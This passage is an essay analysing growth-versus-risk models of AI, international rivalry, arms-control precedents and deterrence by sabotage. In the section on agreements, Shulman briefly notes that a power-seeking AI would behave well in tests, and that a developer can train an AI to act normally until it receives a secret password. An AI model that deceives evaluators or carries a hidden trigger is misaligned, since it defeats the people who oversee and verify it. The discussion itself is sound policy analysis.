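In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the income it has reached. If g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, people should stop when

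v = g/δ.

Here g/δ is 10, so they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Jones starts with a year of life worth about six years of consumption, and this value rises as people get richer.

When people should stop depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, they should continue for 40 years. By then they would be about 55 times richer, having accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling cuts that value to a quarter, they should stop in less than five years, before their consumption has doubled. In that case, they would give up nearly all of Shulman's industrial explosion for safety.

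But Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI greatly reduces deaths from disease, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. This supports Shulman's expectation that voters would demand faster growth if it could soon cure fatal diseases. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares AI with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would often be justified, which a society could afford while still growing very fast.

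The economist Phil Trammell, who has worked on similar models, told Epoch AI that there is probably a fair bit of truth in the idea that wealth increases demand for safety. Richer societies have usually spent a larger share of income on medicine, although that share has fallen slightly in some rich countries in recent years. But he warned that new products could reverse the effect. People would become satisfied and cautious if they only got more of the same goods, but they might risk disaster to get something as desirable as an immortality pill sooner.

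Shulman accepts that people would want more safety, and he has "reasonable hope" that the world would not go at the maximum possible speed. His objection is that Jones's society decides for the whole world, whereas a real government has rivals. Suppose that slowing down alone would reduce a country's risk of an AI catastrophe by r, but falling behind would increase its risk of conquest by m. If its people have V to lose, slowing down is worth

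(r − m) × V − the income given up.

As people get richer, V rises and lost income matters less to them. This makes them more willing to slow down only if r is greater than m. If m is greater, getting richer makes them more anxious to keep up, and their wish for safety becomes a reason to go faster.

The calculation could favour slowing down even without an agreement, if a country's own AI were clearly more dangerous to it than its rivals were. A government with a comfortable lead might be in this position. If countries are nearly level, r may also be small, because a rival's AI could still cause a global catastrophe. A verifiable agreement would both reduce m and increase r. Wiblin thought advancing technology might make such agreements easier to monitor, while growing wealth made people more eager to have them.

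## Evidence on rivalry, restraint and agreement between states

A country's freedom to slow down depends on its rivals. In the past, fear of other states has pushed governments to build railways they had for decades refused to build. But governments have also given up weapons that their own generals wanted to keep.

### Does rivalry speed up adoption?

In *Technological Change and the International System* (*World Politics*, 2021), Milner and Solstad test whether foreign threats lead governments to override domestic opposition to new technology. Existing firms lobby against machines that would replace theirs, and Milner and Solstad cite an estimate that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread.

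In their model, a government chooses how much to support a new technology, on a scale s from 0 to 1, where a low value means that it blocks the technology. It ends up maximising

3V(s, τ) + F(s) + C(s),

where V is the value of being able to withstand a challenge from abroad, τ is how competitive the international system is, F is the effect on existing firms, which prefer a low s, and C is the effect on consumers, who prefer a high one. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers would all suffer if the country lost a conflict. As τ rises, the government supports the technology more, partly because the firms themselves have less reason to resist. But s never reaches 1 in the cases they analyse, so rivalry weakens domestic opposition without ending it.

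They test this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. The outcome is the yearly growth in the amount of each technology per person. To measure competition, they use an index of how unevenly power is spread among states:

concentration = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)],

where n is the number of states. Each state's share is its average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. Milner and Solstad expect less competition when it is high.

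Milner and Solstad estimate that when concentration falls one standard deviation below its average, the use of new technologies grows by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. At those rates, use doubles in about 12 years rather than 16. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, not the reverse. When they excluded televisions and cash machines, which have little military use, the estimated effect was about 20% larger, as one would expect if security was the reason for the faster adoption.

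Rivalry seems to speed up adoption, but by far less than Shulman's argument requires. The index ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the two centuries, and by the same estimate, moving across that full range would add about 7 percentage points a year. A doubling of military spending by a country's neighbours was associated with an increase of at most about a tenth of a percentage point. Shulman could fairly answer that none of these governments faced a rival whose industry might grow thousands of times larger within a year, and that a greater threat should produce a greater response. This is plausible, but it extrapolates far beyond the data.

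The index also points to a problem with Shulman's argument. If two equal states held all the world's power, it would be about 0.71, much higher than in any year of the study. Milner and Solstad argue that when power is concentrated, most countries feel less pressure to keep up, and the great powers can collude more easily, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear technology. An industrial explosion that left two countries far ahead might therefore make joint control easier. The two might still race each other, since there was an enormous arms race during the Cold War, when power was also highly concentrated.

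Their Swedish case is better evidence for Shulman because it shows how quickly fear can change policy. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. In October 1853, the Crimean War broke out more than a thousand miles away. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, parliament soon agreed to fund them, and the state began building within a few years. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15% of government revenue. Swedish politicians had known for years that railways were useful to armies, so the war only made building them seem more urgent.

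Deciding to adopt a technology is easier than using it well, particularly for armed forces. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden, argues in his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that militaries adopt an innovation slowly if it is expensive or requires them to reorganise. Britain completed the first flat-deck aircraft carrier in 1918, for example, but by 1941 the United States and Japan were better at using carriers.

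In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz told Schneider he worried that American companies would lead the world in AI while their government adopted it slowly, and that China might develop the technology later but benefit from it sooner. He had helped run Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of cheap autonomous weapons for the Pacific. Officials had to give Congress more than 40 briefings to move 0.05% of the defence budget to the programme's first round, even though its purpose was to keep up with China. If AI had written the briefings, officials would still have needed Congress to agree.

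War seems to remove such obstacles much faster than rivalry does. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, told Schneider that Ukraine can put an explosives factory next to a town because it is at war, whereas Western governments still have to follow safety standards and satisfy auditors. He also said that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15% to 20% of the time, but that the rate rose above 80%, after about half an hour of training, when AI guided the last few hundred metres. So Ukraine dropped its rules quickly for weapons that plainly worked. The United States, which has a powerful rival but is not being invaded, has kept most of its rules. For Shulman to be right, leaders would have to fear a rival's new factories almost as much as an invasion, and do so while there was still time to respond.

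Horowitz has also questioned how much being first would matter. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he considered the possibility that military AI would spread quickly because private companies were driving its development. A government that expected to catch up quickly would have less reason to race, though one that was ahead would have less time to be careful.

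### Do states give up useful technology?

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, points to a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that states delayed or abandoned, though many people had thought their development inevitable. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis. The number alone doesn't show much, because a case counts against Shulman's argument only if the technology would have worked and a rival could have used it against the country that gave it up. Electric cars, for instance, don't count, since they disappeared in the early twentieth century largely because of poor batteries rather than restraint.

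Biological weapons are a better test. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned states from developing, making or stockpiling these weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Shulman told Patel that the programme had something like 50,000 people.

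In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western intelligence agencies learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

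The United States did hold back alone, but it gave up little. Its nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, and its commanders could not rely on germs to work as planned. The Soviet Union cheated for nearly twenty years, much as one would expect from Shulman's argument when a treaty has no inspections. But the cheating didn't leave the United States helpless, and Shulman thinks the Soviet programme achieved fairly little with the biotechnology of its day. Cheating on a limit on robot factories would be far more dangerous to the side that kept its word.

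An industrial explosion would also be harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine laboratory from the outside. Satellite pictures would show thousands of new factories and power stations. The early stages would be more difficult to monitor, because a car plant that is about to make robots looks like any other.

Political fights over today's AI are a much weaker test, because no country yet has a robot economy to give up. In 2025 some members of Congress sought a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, arguing in part that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. Local opponents also blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of American data centres between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes.

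So warnings about China don't automatically defeat regulation. But a company refused a permit in one county can often build in another, and the United States stayed ahead in AI throughout. These disputes are evidence of what voters and legislators do when delay seems to do little harm, while Shulman's claim is about what they would do if delay might lose them a war.

### Could rivals agree to slow down?

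Shulman hopes that experiments could persuade governments to cooperate, partly because decades of climate research gradually led most governments to act, though less than they should have. But he told Patel that clear evidence about AI might never appear, even if the danger was real. A power-seeking AI would have good reason to behave well in tests, and researchers cannot safely give it a real chance to take over.

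Progress on safety could also undermine an agreement. As researchers fixed the worst behaviour, the estimated risk might fall to 1% or 0.1%, which Shulman expects people to round to zero and go ahead. He still thinks the extra time would be worthwhile, because governments could use it to set up ways of monitoring one another. They have more reason to cooperate when they can watch each other keep a deal over many rounds than when everything depends on a single choice.

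Shulman told Wiblin that he did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development because he thinks a pause would do much more good later, when AI is automating its own research. He also thinks an early voluntary pause would shift influence to the companies and countries that cared least about the risks, though he said he might think differently if it bound all the great powers. If no international deal covers the most dangerous period, he would rather have a race between large blocs, with the leader far enough ahead to spend an extra six months on safety, than a close race between companies.

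A deal on AI software would be hard to check. Shulman pointed out that Russia and China cannot find every hidden flaw in Windows, and that a developer can train an AI to behave normally until it receives a secret password. Checking is hardest for the country that is behind, because its experts and AI systems are weaker. The leader will not want to hand over the model that is the source of its bargaining power.

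Shulman's partial solution relies on the fact that checking an argument is often easier than finding one. The weaker country's AI could cross-examine the stronger country's, under strict rules about evidence that made lies hard to sustain. He thinks this might settle some critical questions even if neither side fully trusted the other's AI. Limits on factories and power stations would be easier to verify but would do nothing about a lead in software.

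Diplomacy has not come close to producing either kind of limit. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was sensible, but it didn't require either country to give up anything it was known to want, and it included no way to check compliance.

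### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also slow each other down without agreeing on anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They agree with Shulman that a state with far better AI could dominate the others, but they expect the others to act first. Rivals could spy on the leading project, corrupt its training runs, cut off its power with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A state that expected this would not try to race far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities.

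Whether the threat is believable depends on what the weaker state would gain by carrying it out. Suppose it thinks there is a chance h that the leader will dominate it, which would cost it L, and a chance s that sabotage would prevent this. Sabotage is then worth trying if

s × h × L > the expected cost of retaliation.

If h is 50% and s is 40%, for example, retaliation has to be less than a fifth as bad as being dominated. Retaliation by a country with nuclear weapons could easily be worse than that.

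Horowitz made a similar criticism when Schneider asked him whether China might attack the United States to stop it from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. He said the idea assumes that AGI is a finish line, that coming second is worthless, and that the attacker knows what to hit and when, all of which he doubts. He thought a leader who was even slightly unsure that AGI would neutralise his nuclear weapons would probably try to catch up before considering war. He added that there are many data centres, and that even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, was very difficult.

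An industrial explosion would be easier to observe than a training run, but after a few doublings there would be too many factories to destroy. A rival would have to attack early, when it was least certain that it needed to, perhaps targeting the chip plants or the largest data centres. Schneider thought a covert campaign was more likely, like Israel's assassinations and sabotage against Iran. This might delay an industrial explosion, but it could also convince the victim that it had to build faster.

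### An authoritarian advantage?

Regulation may slow some rivals more than others. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a state could develop AGI later than its rivals and still build factories faster. A government that faces no elections or independent courts can seize land, ignore the neighbours' objections and direct investment into heavy industry. China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

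Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's output could mean a thirty-year technological lead, and so military dominance. The thirty-year figure presumably comes from the time a rich economy takes to double when it grows at a little over 2% a year. But ordinary growth comes largely from better technology, whereas robot factories could double output by making more of the same machines. Doubling output that way would not bring thirty years' worth of better weapons.

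Some evidence also favours democracies. Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster as they became more democratic, and their estimate implies a difference of one to three percentage points a year between the most and least democratic governments. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that his estimate of yearly doubling holds even under heavy regulation. If so, a democracy could keep many of its rules without falling far behind. However, he bases this on tables of what industries buy from one another, which include the cost of the equipment a rule requires but not the years a builder spends waiting for a permit.

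If the United States led in AI and China led in building factories, each would have an advantage the other feared. This could make it easier to agree on limits on the most advanced AI in exchange for limits on robot factories. It could also push the United States to use its AI lead before China's factories made up for it, and push China to build factories before the United States could use that lead.
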